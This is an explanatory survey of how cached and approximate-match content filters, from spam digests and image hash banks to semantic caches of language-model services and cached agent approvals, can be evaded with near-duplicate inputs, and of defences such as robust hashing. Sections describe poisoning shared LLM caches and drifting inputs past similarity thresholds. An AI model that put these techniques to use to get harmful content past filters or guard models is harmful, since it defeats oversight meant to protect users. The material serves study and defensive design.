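# Evasion of cached and approximate-match content filters by near-duplicate inputs

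## How a filter reuses an earlier decision

A content filter decides whether a message, picture, question or action may go through. The decision rests on a *full check*, which is a complete judgement by a person, a classifier or a language model. Full checks take a lot of work, so many filters store the result in a cache and apply it to later inputs that resemble the one already judged. Mail providers store short digests of known spam, social networks store hashes of images (compact fingerprints computed from the picture), language-model services store answers to earlier questions, and some AI agents store approvals that a user has already given.

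Reusing an earlier decision saves work but also creates a weakness. A *near-duplicate* differs from an earlier input in ways that may or may not change the correct decision, and a cached filter must classify it as "same" or "different" before any full check. Someone who understands where the filter draws that line can craft an input that the filter will misclassify. A slightly altered copy of a banned picture may be treated as new, or a harmful request may be treated as one the filter has already allowed.

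### The lookup

For each request, a system that reuses decisions computes a *key*, a short representation of the input, and searches its stored keys for a match. If it finds one (a *hit*), it returns the stored result and skips the full check. If it finds none (a *miss*), it runs the full check and stores the result under the new key for reuse on similar requests. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for language-model services.

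"Match" needs a definition, and in most of the systems discussed here the definition is a number. Write s(k, k′) for the similarity of two keys and τ for the *threshold*. A request with key k then hits when at least one stored key kᵢ satisfies s(k, kᵢ) ≥ τ. (Some systems measure distance instead, and the inequality turns round.)

*A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a cache whose key is an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that a language model computes so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The cache measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way, and uses a threshold of 0.90 for a match. In the paper's example, a user asks for "weather India" and then for "India weather forecast". The two keys score about 0.94, so the cache returns the first answer again without running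 the language model that writes answers.

The designer of such a system chooses the key, the threshold, the stored decision, the scope and the lifetime. The key matters most, because whatever it leaves out cannot affect the match. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Query Similarity* that two requests with almost the same wording can need different answers, because the person to be protected, the asker's authorisation, the supporting evidence or the state of a tool has changed. They propose using similarity to find a candidate and a separate test to decide whether to reuse it.

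The stored decision can be a whole answer, as in the weather example, or an instruction. Meta, for example, keeps collections of image hashes called Media Matching Service banks, each with an action attached. According to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, a match can make the system delete a post, cover it with a warning screen, or ignore it because reviewers have already found the image harmless.

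*Scope* is the set of users, sessions or tasks that may share a stored decision. The web-search cache keeps each session's entries separate for privacy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that giving each user a separate cache also helps security, because one user's entry can't reach another user. However, separate caches produce fewer hits because fewer people share entries, and many nearly identical entries are stored several times.

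*Lifetime* is how long a stored decision can be used before the system must run a new full check. A lifetime of five minutes is suitable for information about the weather. Image banks can keep an entry for much longer, which is sensible when a picture's meaning does not change but also keeps incorrect entries in use.

### Why services reuse decisions

*Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 33% of requests are repeated or similar, both in web searches and in conversations with language models, though the search studies it cites date from 2001 to 2003. On social networks, repetition is often the whole problem, since users may upload the same terrorist video thousands of times. Meta (2022) released its free Hasher-Matcher-Actioner software to help other platforms find copies of an image or video and act on them "en masse", and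 it expected smaller companies to benefit most.

Full checks also take a lot of time and resources. Rahalkar and Virgaonkar (2022), in *SoK*, describe large platforms as using software to pick out suspicious material and pass it to human moderators, whose time is limited. Automated checks now take more computation too, because some recent guard models write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) calculates that a chain of |c| tokens (word fragments) takes |c| + 1 successive passes through the model, while a plain classifier takes one. A chain of 300 tokens therefore takes 301 passes, although each pass after the first needs less computation in practice because the model keeps its intermediate results.

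An alternative to caching is to reduce the computation the full check needs. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a small classifier and a reasoning guard on the same data and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy, while the small model needed roughly a hundredth of the computation. Na adds that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. If the result holds on harder cases, each cache hit saves less computation, which weakens the argument for tolerating wrong hits.

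The remaining attraction is consistency. Two moderators may disagree about the same picture, but a stored decision treats every copy alike, even when the decision is wrong. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a figure on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank for criminal organisations, and in January 2022 Facebook removed the post because it matched the bank entry. Users appealed against 215 removals of the same image and won 210. Meta had told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank, yet the cartoon got in. The successful appeals set off an internal alert, but the image was still in the bank a month later.

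The Oversight Board asked Meta to limit how long a wrong entry remains after someone flags it. Meta reported in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that some of its teams were building ways to send such entries back for review, and that it was in the early stages of testing a "hygiene sweep" based on appeals.

### Exact, normalised and approximate matching

The kind of matching determines how much a new input can differ from a stored one and still match it. Suppose a filter has blocked the message "Claim your free prize today" and stored that decision, and three more messages then arrive.

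*Exact matching* reuses a decision only when the new input is identical to an earlier one. The key is usually a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length code that changes completely when a single character of the input changes, so comparing two keys shows whether the inputs are identical but not how similar they are.

*Exact matching after normalisation* removes differences that the designer considers meaningless, then checks whether the results are identical. It may convert capitals to lowercase, delete punctuation and extra spaces, and replace different computer codes for the same visible letter with a single code.

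*Approximate matching* gives a score, and a threshold separates hits from misses. *Approximate Matching*, a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014), recommends a score between 0 and 1. The example uses a very simple score, calculated after normalisation: the number of different words that both messages contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

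| New message | Exact | Normalised | Word-overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM your free prize today!! | miss | hit | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Claim your free gift today | miss | miss | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| Never claim your free prize today | miss | miss | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

The second message is the same scam in other words, and the third is a warning against it. At a threshold of 0.60 the filter blocks both, and at 0.80 it lets the reworded scam through but still blocks the warning. No threshold gets both right, because the warning resembles the blocked message more closely than the reworded scam does. Modern keys do much better than word counts, but they also measure resemblance, and messages that resemble each other can still require different decisions.

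Exact matching is safe against accidental confusion, but it still depends on computing the lookup key from the right data. Rahalkar and Virgaonkar recount an attack on Facebook's system for reporting abusive attachments in encrypted chats. The system recognised duplicate attachments by a hash of the encrypted file, and researchers showed that one encrypted file could open as either a harmful picture or a harmless one, depending on which of two encryption keys was used. The system treated the two as duplicates, and only the harmless picture reached the moderators. This was a *collision*, in which two inputs with different meanings have matching lookup keys, and it did not require approximate matching.

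Normalisation makes a smaller assumption, that the differences it removes don't matter. When Zhang and colleagues built a test set of software tools for agents, they ignored case, spacing and punctuation in the tools' names, but merged two tools only if they also shared a programming language and an equivalent set of parameters. That caution is sensible because capital letters, which rarely matter in spam, do matter in a password or in a file name on many computers.

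Designers accept the risks of approximate matching because stricter matching often finds very little. *SemanticALLI* (2026) reports that, on 500 prompts, exact matching produced no hits and approximate matching at a threshold of 0.90 produced 194. The figures would differ for other prompts, and a hit means only that the score passed the threshold.

### Blocklist match and cached allow

A hit reuses a stored decision, so its effect on security depends on what that decision was. In a *blocklist match*, a hit blocks the input, so an evader wants a miss. In a *cached allow*, a hit allows the input or serves the stored answer, so an evader wants a hit. Meta's banks can hold both kinds of entry, since one image may be marked for deletion and another marked to be ignored.

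In 2014, Breitinger and colleagues wrote that approximate matching could help to block known bad files "and (by extension) anything closely resembling them". They thought it much less useful for lists of approved files, because malicious content can be very similar to benign content. In their example, a copy of ssh (a standard program for logging in to remote computers) with a secret back door added would approximately match the genuine program.

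A cache can err by applying a stored decision that is wrong for the new input (a *false hit*) or by failing to find a stored decision that would have been right (a *false miss*).

| | False hit | False miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocklist match** | The filter blocks an acceptable input. The honest sender is harmed. Usually nobody gains, except perhaps someone who wanted the material gone. | A banned item gets past the list. The evader gains. The people whom the block would have protected are harmed. |
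| **Cached allow** | The system permits or answers an input on the strength of a decision that does not fit it. The evader gains. Whoever relies on the permission or the answer is harmed. | The full check runs although a stored decision would have served. Nobody gains. The operator pays for the check and the user waits. |

Writing on language-model caches tends to treat false misses as harmless. *MemBoost* (2026) notes that a false hit can make an answer wrong, while a false miss only loses a potential saving. *MeanCache* (2024) adds that after a false hit the user has to notice the wrong answer and ask again, whereas a false miss goes on to the model without any effort from the user. In one of its comparisons, the open-source cache GPTCache produced 54 false hits and MeanCache's own design produced 3. Treating false misses as harmless is right for a cached allow, but it would be a serious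 mistake for a blocklist, where a false miss is a successful evasion.

An input that avoids a blocklist match gets through if the filter allows unmatched material, but it may well still be blocked if every miss triggers a full check. With a cached allow, the attacker need not be the one who gets the hit. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker asks a crafted question to place a harmful answer in a shared cache, and the false hit happens later, when somebody else asks an honest question.

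False misses are also hard to count. A wrongly blocked user can appeal, and appeals revealed 210 mistakes about one cartoon. But a log of misses records only that the system found no match, not whether it should have found one. Baral and colleagues therefore base their measure of a production cache on the share of requests that hit.

Lowering the match threshold τ can make a blocklist harder to evade and a cached allow easier to abuse. For one stored key, let M(τ) be the set of all inputs that score at least τ against it. Lowering τ can add inputs to this set but never removes any. It can therefore leave fewer harmful variants outside M(τ), where a blocklist evader needs one, and put more harmful inputs inside it, where someone abusing a cached allow needs one. Across a whole cache the relation is less strict, because a lower threshold also produces fewer misses and therefore fewer stored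 keys. For honest users, a lower threshold means more wrongful blocks from a blocklist and faster answers from a cached allow, some of them wrong.

Measurements on language-model caches, which are cached allows, are consistent with this pattern. Liang and colleagues report the *benign hit rate*, which is the share of near-duplicates from honest users that hit, and the *attack hit rate*, which is the share of crafted inputs that produce the false hit the attacker wants. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 in steps of 0.025, the attack hit rate declined gradually.

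Raising the similarity threshold also reduces reuse. On the English part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, *InstCache* (2024) measured GPTCache's hit rate at 22.00% with a threshold of 0.90 and 17.68% with 0.95, a loss of about a fifth of the hits. These rates count the matches GPTCache reported, and when a language model compared the matched questions, the results did not reliably show that they meant the same thing.

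A store that holds both blocks and permissions therefore has no single good threshold. Loosening the threshold to catch altered copies of banned material also makes every stored permission apply to more inputs. The designer can set a separate threshold for each kind of stored decision, but language-model caches have not usually been tuned this finely. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) describes earlier systems as applying one uniform policy to every type of query.

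## Why a tolerant match can be evaded

Approximate matching has to ignore small changes, which an evader can make deliberately. An ordinary cryptographic hash avoids this problem because even a tiny change to the input scrambles the whole output, a property Zhang and colleagues call the *avalanche effect*. In a strict version, flipping one input bit gives every output bit a 50% chance of flipping, so a person searching for an input with a particular hash cannot tell whether they are getting closer.

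A key for approximate matching needs the opposite property, *locality*, which means that similar inputs get similar keys. Without it, a reworded question would never match a stored one. Fast search over such keys often uses *locality-sensitive hashing* (LSH). *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) describes its simplest form. Suppose each key has 1,000 bits and the system picks a position at random 20 times. Two keys that differ in 10 bits agree at all the chosen positions with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, while two that differ in 200 bits do so with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If the system draws five such sets of positions and looks for agreement on at least one set, the probabilities rise to 99.98% and about 6%. It then measures the real distance only to the few stored keys that pass this test, which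 saves comparing the new key with every stored one.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a cache's hit rate conflicts with its resistance to collisions. A high hit rate requires the distance between the keys of similar prompts to approach zero, while collision resistance, on their account, requires the same distance to approach its maximum. The conflict arises whether the cache compares a similarity score with a threshold or sorts keys into buckets by LSH. They conclude that caches keyed on meaning are inherently vulnerable, and they support the argument with a bound on how many hits must be false.

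### A lower bound on false hits

Let h be the hit rate, and let c be the share of queries for which reusing the stored decision would be correct. A correct hit has to be a hit and also a case in which reuse is correct, so correct hits make up at most a share c of all queries. The other hits, which make up at least h − c of all queries, are false. Dividing by h gives the share of hits that are false:

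Pr[false | hit] ≥ (h − c) / h = 1 − c/h.

If 300 of 1,000 queries could correctly reuse a stored decision and the cache hits on 400, at least 100 of those hits, or 25%, are false. The rate is this low only if the cache correctly matches all 300. If it correctly matches only 200 of them, half of its hits are false.

Now suppose the cache hits on only 250 queries. The formula gives 1 − 0.30/0.25 = −0.2, and this bound is uninformative because a probability is never negative. All 250 hits might be correct, or all might be false, since reuse would be wrong for 700 queries.

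The bound can be used to check an advertised hit rate. Baral and colleagues report that 33% of requests are repeated or similar. If c were 33%, a cache that hit on half of all requests would be wrong in at least a third of its hits. The true c is probably lower, because similar requests don't always need the same answer.

The bound is weak support for the claimed conflict, though. Its derivation uses no fact about similarity, thresholds or embeddings, so it would hold equally for a cache that hit at random. It shows only that a cache cannot correctly reuse decisions more often than reuse is correct. A key that perfectly separated the cases where reuse is correct from those where it isn't would have h = c and a bound of zero, however much rewording it tolerated.

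### Average errors and deliberate ones

The probabilities in the bound are averages over the queries that arrive, so they may not apply to queries an attacker chooses. A cache might produce no false hits in a month of honest traffic and still wrongly match a strange string of words that no honest user would type. Conversely, a cache with 25% false hits might only be giving yesterday's weather to people who asked for today's, which is a nuisance but of little use to an attacker.

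The bound leads to an attack only if someone with realistic access to the system can find, with reasonable effort, an input whose key matches a chosen stored key but whose correct decision is different. The mere existence of such inputs is not enough, because any key shorter than the inputs it represents must give some of them the same value, even if the key is a cryptographic hash. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes the aim of a secure design as a regime in which wrong outputs "exist but are hard to find".

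Locality, meaning that similar inputs have similar keys, helps an attacker find a match, because the attacker can see which changes bring the key closer to the target. Zhang and colleagues take this premise from earlier work on *adversarial examples* (inputs optimised to mislead a model), and their attacks on language-model caches support it for the embedding models they tested. *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*, by Holmgren, Liu and colleagues, cites the case of NeuralHash, a hash Apple designed to recognise similar images. People found completely different images that it identified as similar.

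The keys that people have attacked are vulnerable, but calling the vulnerability inherent to tolerant matching is too strong. The avalanche effect makes any small change to an input scramble its hash, while a cache only needs protection against matches between inputs that require different decisions. Boyle and colleagues constructed a hash that keeps close inputs close and also makes it hard to find two distant inputs that match. The construction works for one measure of distance, the number of bits in which two inputs differ. It would protect a content filter in the same way only if that number also indicated which inputs require different decisions.

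### Close keys with different verdicts

A similarity threshold usually doesn't separate inputs that should get the same decision from inputs that shouldn't. In the earlier example of the prize message, adding the word "never" turned a scam into a warning, yet the warning scored closer to the blocked message than the reworded scam did. An embedding can do better than a word count, but for every stored decision it still has to place one-word reversals like this outside the threshold and complete rewrites inside it.

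Images have the same problem. Suppose a black image of 28 × 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, shows a white minus sign nine pixels wide and one pixel high. Painting eight more pixels white turns the minus into a plus. If distance is the sum of all changes in brightness, the two images are 8 × 255 = 2,040 apart. Brightening each of the original image's 775 black pixels by 3 levels, which few people would notice, produces a larger distance of 775 × 3 = 2,325. A threshold wide enough to match the slightly brighter copy will therefore also match the plus sign.

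A distance threshold separates two decisions only if every input that needs the same decision as the stored item is closer to it than every input that needs a different one. When this condition fails, an evader can get past a blocklist by editing a blocked input heavily while keeping its meaning, which moves its key out of range. If the filter has instead cached an "allow" decision, the evader can make a small edit that changes the allowed input's meaning but keeps its key in range.

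In *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates*, Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025) say they use ℓ₁ distance, the sum of brightness changes in the example above, as a proxy for perceptual similarity between images. The proxy is reasonable for their purpose, which is to force an evader to distort a picture badly before it escapes a match, because random-looking noise spoils a picture roughly in proportion to the amount of noise. It is much less suitable for a crop or a mirror image, which changes many pixels but leaves the subject recognisable. No key contains everything that a decision depends on, so another approach is to test something besides the query. Liang and colleagues do this by also comparing the opening words of the answers.

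### Drift through chained matches

So far, each new input has matched an item that received a full check. Some caches could also store the new input after a hit, to recognise more variants later. Small differences could then add up over successive matches, until the cache accepts an input that is well outside the tolerance of the item that was fully checked.

Suppose a cache accepts any key within 15 degrees of a stored one (a cosine similarity of at least 0.966). The first item passes a full check and is stored. The second is 15 degrees away, so it matches the first and is stored as a new reference. If each later item moves another 15 degrees in the same direction, the fourth match applies the original decision to an item 60 degrees from the first.

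| Hit | Angle from the previous item | Angle from the fully checked item | Similarity to the fully checked item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 2 | 15° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 3 | 15° | 45° | 0.71 |
| 4 | 15° | 60° | 0.50 |

The last item would clearly fail to match the original if the two were compared directly. But every comparison the filter made was within the threshold, so the logged match scores would not look unusual.

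Ordinary users' inputs drift more slowly than this because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and unplanned changes tend to point in unrelated directions. Four steps of 15 degrees, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, end about 30 degrees from the starting point, with a similarity of 0.966⁴ ≈ 0.87. Reaching the full 60 degrees requires someone to keep changing the input in the same direction, so a test on ordinary users would understate how far a deliberate sequence can drift.

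Storing only fully checked items stops the accumulation. The second hit in the table is 30 degrees from the only stored reference, so it becomes a miss and gets a full check. Every input that reuses a decision is then within 15 degrees of one that was fully checked. The procedure published by Liang and colleagues has this property because it adds a cache entry only after a miss. The rule reduces the number of hits, since a harmless rewording of a rewording may now need its own check, and it does not prevent a wrong match in a single step.

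In a blocklist, the same chaining harms honest users. If each blocked near-copy becomes a new banned reference, the blocked region spreads until it covers acceptable material. Resetting an entry's expiry timer on every hit can also cause a related problem, because a popular entry then never expires and the result of one full check can remain in force indefinitely.

### Guarantees against adaptive queries

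The usual guarantees for approximate search assume that all queries are fixed before the system makes its random choices. In the LSH example, two keys that differ in 10 bits fail to meet in any of the five draws about one time in 5,000, averaged over possible draws. But a running system makes its draws once and keeps them, so a given query gets the same result every time, and a user who sees the results can use them to choose the next query.

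Kapralov and colleagues proved that an adaptive user can find a false miss in far fewer queries than random attempts would need. If δ is the failure probability of the search and cr is the greatest distance at which it may return a match, an adaptive user can succeed in a number of queries proportional to log(cr) × log(1/δ), while random attempts need on the order of 1/δ. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 200 queries compared with a million when δ is one in a million and cr is 1,000. The proof requires a stored item that is fairly isolated from the others, and it does not cover every setting of the search. The result matters most for blocklists because the error it produces is a false miss.

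A filter can remove this error by comparing each new key with every stored key, but the work grows with the size of the collection. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that take less work. They are designed to withstand an adversary who chooses the stored items, has unlimited computing power and picks each query after seeing all the earlier answers. With high probability, the search still answers correctly, either for a number of queries fixed in advance or, in one version, for every possible query. The extra computing resources needed depend on how the method hides or removes the effect of its random choices.

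| Method | Memory, compared with ordinary LSH | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Return a random one of the valid matches, so that the answer reveals little about the draws | About the same | Grows when many stored items lie just beyond the matching distance |
| Keep many independent copies and combine their results with added noise | At least about √Q times as much | Longer than ordinary LSH, but still less than comparing everything |
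| Build enough tables to be correct for every possible query | About d times as much, for keys of d bits | About the same |

For a million queries, √Q is 1,000, so the second method would need roughly a thousand times as much memory as the first. But with the first method, an attacker who can add entries to the cache can slow the search by crowding them into the region that takes more computation to search.

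Protection takes far fewer resources where a filter needs only exact matching. A *Bloom filter* is a compact record of a set of items. It always returns "yes" for a member, and does so for a non-member with some small probability ε. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, give the example of a mail service that stores its approved senders this way. An attacker can send mail to their own account to learn which sender addresses pass, and might use the results to predict many other addresses that the filter wrongly accepts. In this report's terms, these are false hits in a cached allow.

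Naor and Yogev showed how to keep the error rate at about ε however many queries the attacker makes, as long as the attacker has realistic computing power. The filter scrambles each address with a secret key, then looks up the result. This adds one scrambling operation to each lookup and λ bits of memory, where λ is the length of the key. An ordinary filter for a million addresses with an error rate of one in a thousand needs about 10 million bits, and a typical key would add 128. They also built a version that uses the encryption instructions in modern processors, and report that it is essentially as fast as insecure filters.

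The guarantee depends on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Naor and Yogev proved that without them, no memory-saving filter can be secure against an unlimited number of queries. They also give a different construction that is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but its memory grows with the number of queries it must withstand.

Scrambling does little harm here because only identical addresses have to match. An approximate cache needs similar inputs to stay close together to produce hits, and scrambling them this way would separate them.

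Because some filters err even with honest users, a guarantee for them must also carefully define what counts as a successful attack. In Naor and Yogev's test, the attacker names one new address after making queries and succeeds if it passes more often than ε. Lotan and Naor, in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, favour a stricter test in which the attacker may also decline to guess. A correct guess scores 1/ε and a wrong one loses 1/(1 − ε), so blind guessing scores zero on average.

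Take ε = 1%, and suppose that in one attempt out of 200 the attacker becomes certain of an address that will pass, and in the rest has no address that will. If forced to guess every time, the attacker succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, which is below the 1% expected by chance. An attacker who may decline guesses only when certain and earns 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 on average, so the filter fails the test. The test that allows declining is stricter and closer to real abuse, since a spammer can wait for a good opportunity. Naor and Yogev's scrambled filter passes it. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2025) extends work on such guarantees to filters that use a learned model to save memory.

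The strongest results for approximate matching concern *property-preserving hashes*. Such a hash compresses each input into a short digest, and a separate procedure can determine from two digests alone whether the inputs have some relation, such as differing in at most t bits. Boyle and colleagues grade the guarantees by what the attacker can see: nothing, only the results of comparisons, the digests as well, or the hash function. Under the strongest guarantee, an attacker who has the complete function still cannot feasibly find a pair of inputs that the comparison misjudges.

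Their first construction selects many small, overlapping groups of bit positions and applies a cryptographic hash to each group separately. If two inputs are close, most of their groups are identical, so most of the hashes match. If the inputs are far apart, many groups differ, and an attacker would have to find collisions in the cryptographic hash to make the digests agree.

The construction's digest is a fixed fraction of the input's length, so it can still be long, and the construction tolerates only distances that are small relative to that length. It also leaves a gap between "close" and "far" in which it may return either result. Boyle and colleagues proved that, for distances around half the input's length n, no compressing hash gives the guarantee with a gap as narrow as about √n/2.

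For small distances, later work removed the gap. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (Fleischhacker and Simkin, 2020) achieved an exact threshold but relied on a new cryptographic assumption. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) replaced that assumption with a well-studied one about lattices. Holmgren and colleagues then shortened the digest further and proved that any such hash needs at least t × log₂(n/t) bits, even if it only has to work for inputs chosen in advance.

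For an input of a million bits and a tolerance of 1,000 changed bits, the key must be at least about 10,000 bits long. For a tolerance of 100,000 changed bits, the minimum is about 332,000 bits, a third of the input's length. No key of a few hundred bits can provide the guarantee at either tolerance.

Asghar and colleagues applied the idea to brightness changes in images. Their hash guarantees that two images within a chosen distance will match, even if the attacker knows the function, so an evader has to change the image by more than that distance. They do not prove the same protection against deliberate collisions, so the method suits a blocklist better than cached allow decisions.

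The computation is also slow. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels divided into 1,000 blocks, the reported time per block is 0.0128 seconds for changes of 1% and up to 0.2641 seconds for changes of 14%. Processed one after another, the blocks would take about 13 seconds and up to 4.4 minutes, although a system can process them in parallel. The digest also grows with the tolerance. For a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, it becomes as long as the image itself once the threshold reaches about 650, which is less than one brightness level per pixel.

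Holmgren and colleagues describe a more common way to compare complicated objects. A system converts each object into a list of features that it has or lacks, then counts the differences between the lists. A robust hash can protect the count, but not the conversion, from manipulation, so an evader who can alter a picture's features without altering its meaning still gets past the filter.

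## Text and file digests in spam filtering

Spammers usually send one message to a very large number of people, so a few recipients who recognise it can protect the rest. Around 2000, programmers began to build shared filters on this idea. People judge whether a message is spam, and the filter stores a short digest of each spam message in a blocklist. It looks up later messages by their digests, so the sender wants the lookup to find no match.

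### Shared digest systems

When a recipient marks a message as spam, the mail program computes a digest of it and sends the digest to a shared database. When another mail server receives a similar message, it computes that message's digest, looks up the number of matching reports in the database, and blocks the message if the number is high enough. The servers exchange only digests, so they don't have to share their users' mail.

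Three well-known systems differ in what they digest and what they count.

| System | What it digests | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) | The message, with some checksums that ignore small differences | Recipients of matching messages, whether or not anyone complained |
| Vipul's Razor | Parts of the message | Reports from people who judged it to be spam, weighted by each person's record |
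| Pyzor | Selected lines, after removing items such as addresses and links | Reports of spam and, separately, reports that the message is legitimate |

A count of recipients can't distinguish spam from a popular newsletter. Sarafijanovic, Perez and Le Boudec (2008) point out in *Improving Digest-Based Collaborative Spam Detection* that a filter that relies on bulk alone needs each recipient to keep a list of the bulk senders they want to hear from. Counting complaints avoids that problem, but people disagree about what is spam. *P2P-Based Collaborative Spam Detection and Filtering* gives the example of a job advertisement, which annoys one recipient but may be useful to another.

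Any shared filter also lets the first copies of a message through. Kong, Rezaei and colleagues (2005), in *Let Your CyberAlter Ego Share Information and Manage Spam*, simulated a filter on a real network of 56,969 email addresses. In each run, 500 copies of one spam message arrived one after another, and the filter blocked a copy if it found at least two earlier reports. The first two copies always got through, which capped the detection rate at 498/500, or 99.6%. The filter came very close to that rate, but the copies were all identical. Kong and colleagues add that such a filter would be useless if every copy were unique.

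Most spam runs fall between these extremes. Suppose the filter needs T matching reports to block a message, every recipient reports the message, and a new copy matches each earlier one with probability q. About T/q copies will then get through before the filter starts blocking. With T = 2, that is 2 copies if q = 1 and 20 if q = 0.1. With T = 20 and q = 0.1, it is 200 copies, or 40% of Kong's spam run. A sender can therefore get more copies through by varying them, even if many still match.

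A low T also makes it easier for malicious users to get honest mail blocked by reporting it as spam. In another simulation, Kong and colleagues added 250 users who reported messages from popular mailing lists as spam. Detection of real spam did not get worse, but the filter blocked honest messages. Weighting each report by the reporter's position in the email network, much as Google's PageRank weights web pages by their links, cut these errors by about half. The simulation assumed that malicious users tend to have few contacts, so the benefit would be smaller against attackers who had built up or stolen well-connected accounts.

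### Nilsimsa and a disputed test

Nilsimsa is designed to give similar messages similar digests. *An Open Digest-based Technique for Spam Detection* (Damiani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2004) explains how it works and tests a modified version.

A window of five characters slides along the text. At each step, the program takes groups of three characters (*trigrams*) from the window, and a hash function assigns each trigram to one of 256 counters. At the end, each counter becomes one bit of the digest, 1 if the counter is high and 0 if it is low. The original program compared each counter with the average. Damiani and colleagues used the median instead, because a sender could manipulate the average more easily.

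Nilsimsa scores the similarity of two 256-bit digests by counting the bits on which they agree and subtracting 128. Identical digests score 128, and two random ones score 0 on average. Nilsimsa's designer proposed a threshold of 24, or about 152 matching bits. Damiani and colleagues raised it to 54, or about 182 bits, to avoid flagging legitimate mail as spam.

They based this choice on a model that treats each bit as a coin toss. Under that model, two unrelated messages match at the new threshold with probability 7.39 × 10⁻¹², so a new message has less than one chance in 100,000 of matching any of a million stored digests. For the old threshold they give a probability of 1.35 × 10⁻⁴. The model actually gives roughly ten times that, which strengthens their case for a higher threshold. They found no false hits when they tested the new threshold on 2,500 legitimate messages and 2,500 spam messages.

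They also tested four ways of disguising a message.

| Disguise | Largest change tested | Result at a threshold of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters at the end | 250% of the original length | Copies still matched |
| Synonyms | 20% of the text | Copies still matched |
| Characters that look alike, such as "3" for "e" | 30% of the text | Matching failed at about 20% |
| Added text chosen to change particular counters | 20% of the original length | Matching failed at about 10% |

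Adding random characters changes the digest little because it raises all the counters by similar amounts, but scattered substitutions change it more. Damiani and colleagues count 120 altered trigrams when five separate characters are changed, but only 66 when a five-letter word is replaced, because the trigrams around neighbouring letters overlap. They considered the result for look-alike characters satisfactory because a message with a fifth of its characters replaced is hard to read.

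Sarafijanovic and colleagues repeated the test with random characters and reached a different conclusion. They took 20 spam messages from a public collection, made two padded copies of each and compared the copies. Their results closely followed the original curve up to 250% filler. When they continued to 800%, the average score fell below the threshold soon after the point where the original test had stopped. Because filler is so easy to add, withstanding only the amounts in the original test gives little protection.

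An average score also does not show how many copies fail to match. Sarafijanovic and colleagues therefore measured the probability that two copies of the same spam matched, and found that it fell as they added filler. A filter would still catch some copies, but more of each spam run would get through before the filter had enough matching reports.

The measured and predicted match rates differed more for good mail. Sarafijanovic and colleagues compared 50 good emails with a database of 100 others, half spam and half good. At the threshold of 54, a good email matched an unrelated one about 2% of the time, or 7.5% if the digest included the headers. The coin-toss model had predicted a probability almost three billion times smaller than 2%.

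The model failed because the bits of real digests are not random. Some trigrams are much more common than others in any language, so unrelated messages tend to have high counters in the same places. Legitimate emails also quote each other and discuss the same topics. The legitimate messages in the first study came from a single discussion forum, which may not have represented ordinary mail. The second study used a small sample, and Sarafijanovic and colleagues acknowledge that a programming error in either experiment could explain the difference. But they argue that a filter with many false hits on one realistic collection is hard to trust, even if it has none on another.

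At a 2% chance-match rate, a legitimate email compared with 1,000 unrelated digests would produce 20 chance matches on average, so a filter that required only two reports would block it. In a separate paper, Sarafijanovic (2008) explains that chance matches force the filter to require a higher count, which lets through a larger part of each spam run. Raising the similarity threshold to 90 reduced chance matches almost tenfold, but they were still too common for practical use, and the filter could more easily miss padded spam.

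### Shingles, MinHash and banding

Another family of methods splits a message into overlapping pieces called *shingles*, such as every run of three consecutive words. The similarity s of two messages is the word-overlap score from the earlier prize-message example, computed with shingles instead of single words.

Comparing every shingle of every message would take too much work, so a filter can use *MinHash*. A hash function gives each shingle a random-looking number, and the filter stores only the smallest number for each message. Two messages have the same smallest number with probability s, because every shingle in the combined set is equally likely to get the smallest number, and both messages store that number only if both contain that shingle. If the filter repeats this with 100 hash functions, it can estimate s from the share of the 100 numbers that match.

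*Banding* applies the locality-sensitive hashing described earlier to these numbers. The filter divides them into b bands of r numbers each, then looks for stored messages that agree with the new one on a whole band. A single band agrees with probability sʳ, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

The table shows this probability for two ways of dividing 100 numbers.

| Similarity s | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
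|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.00006 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | over 0.999 | 0.68 |

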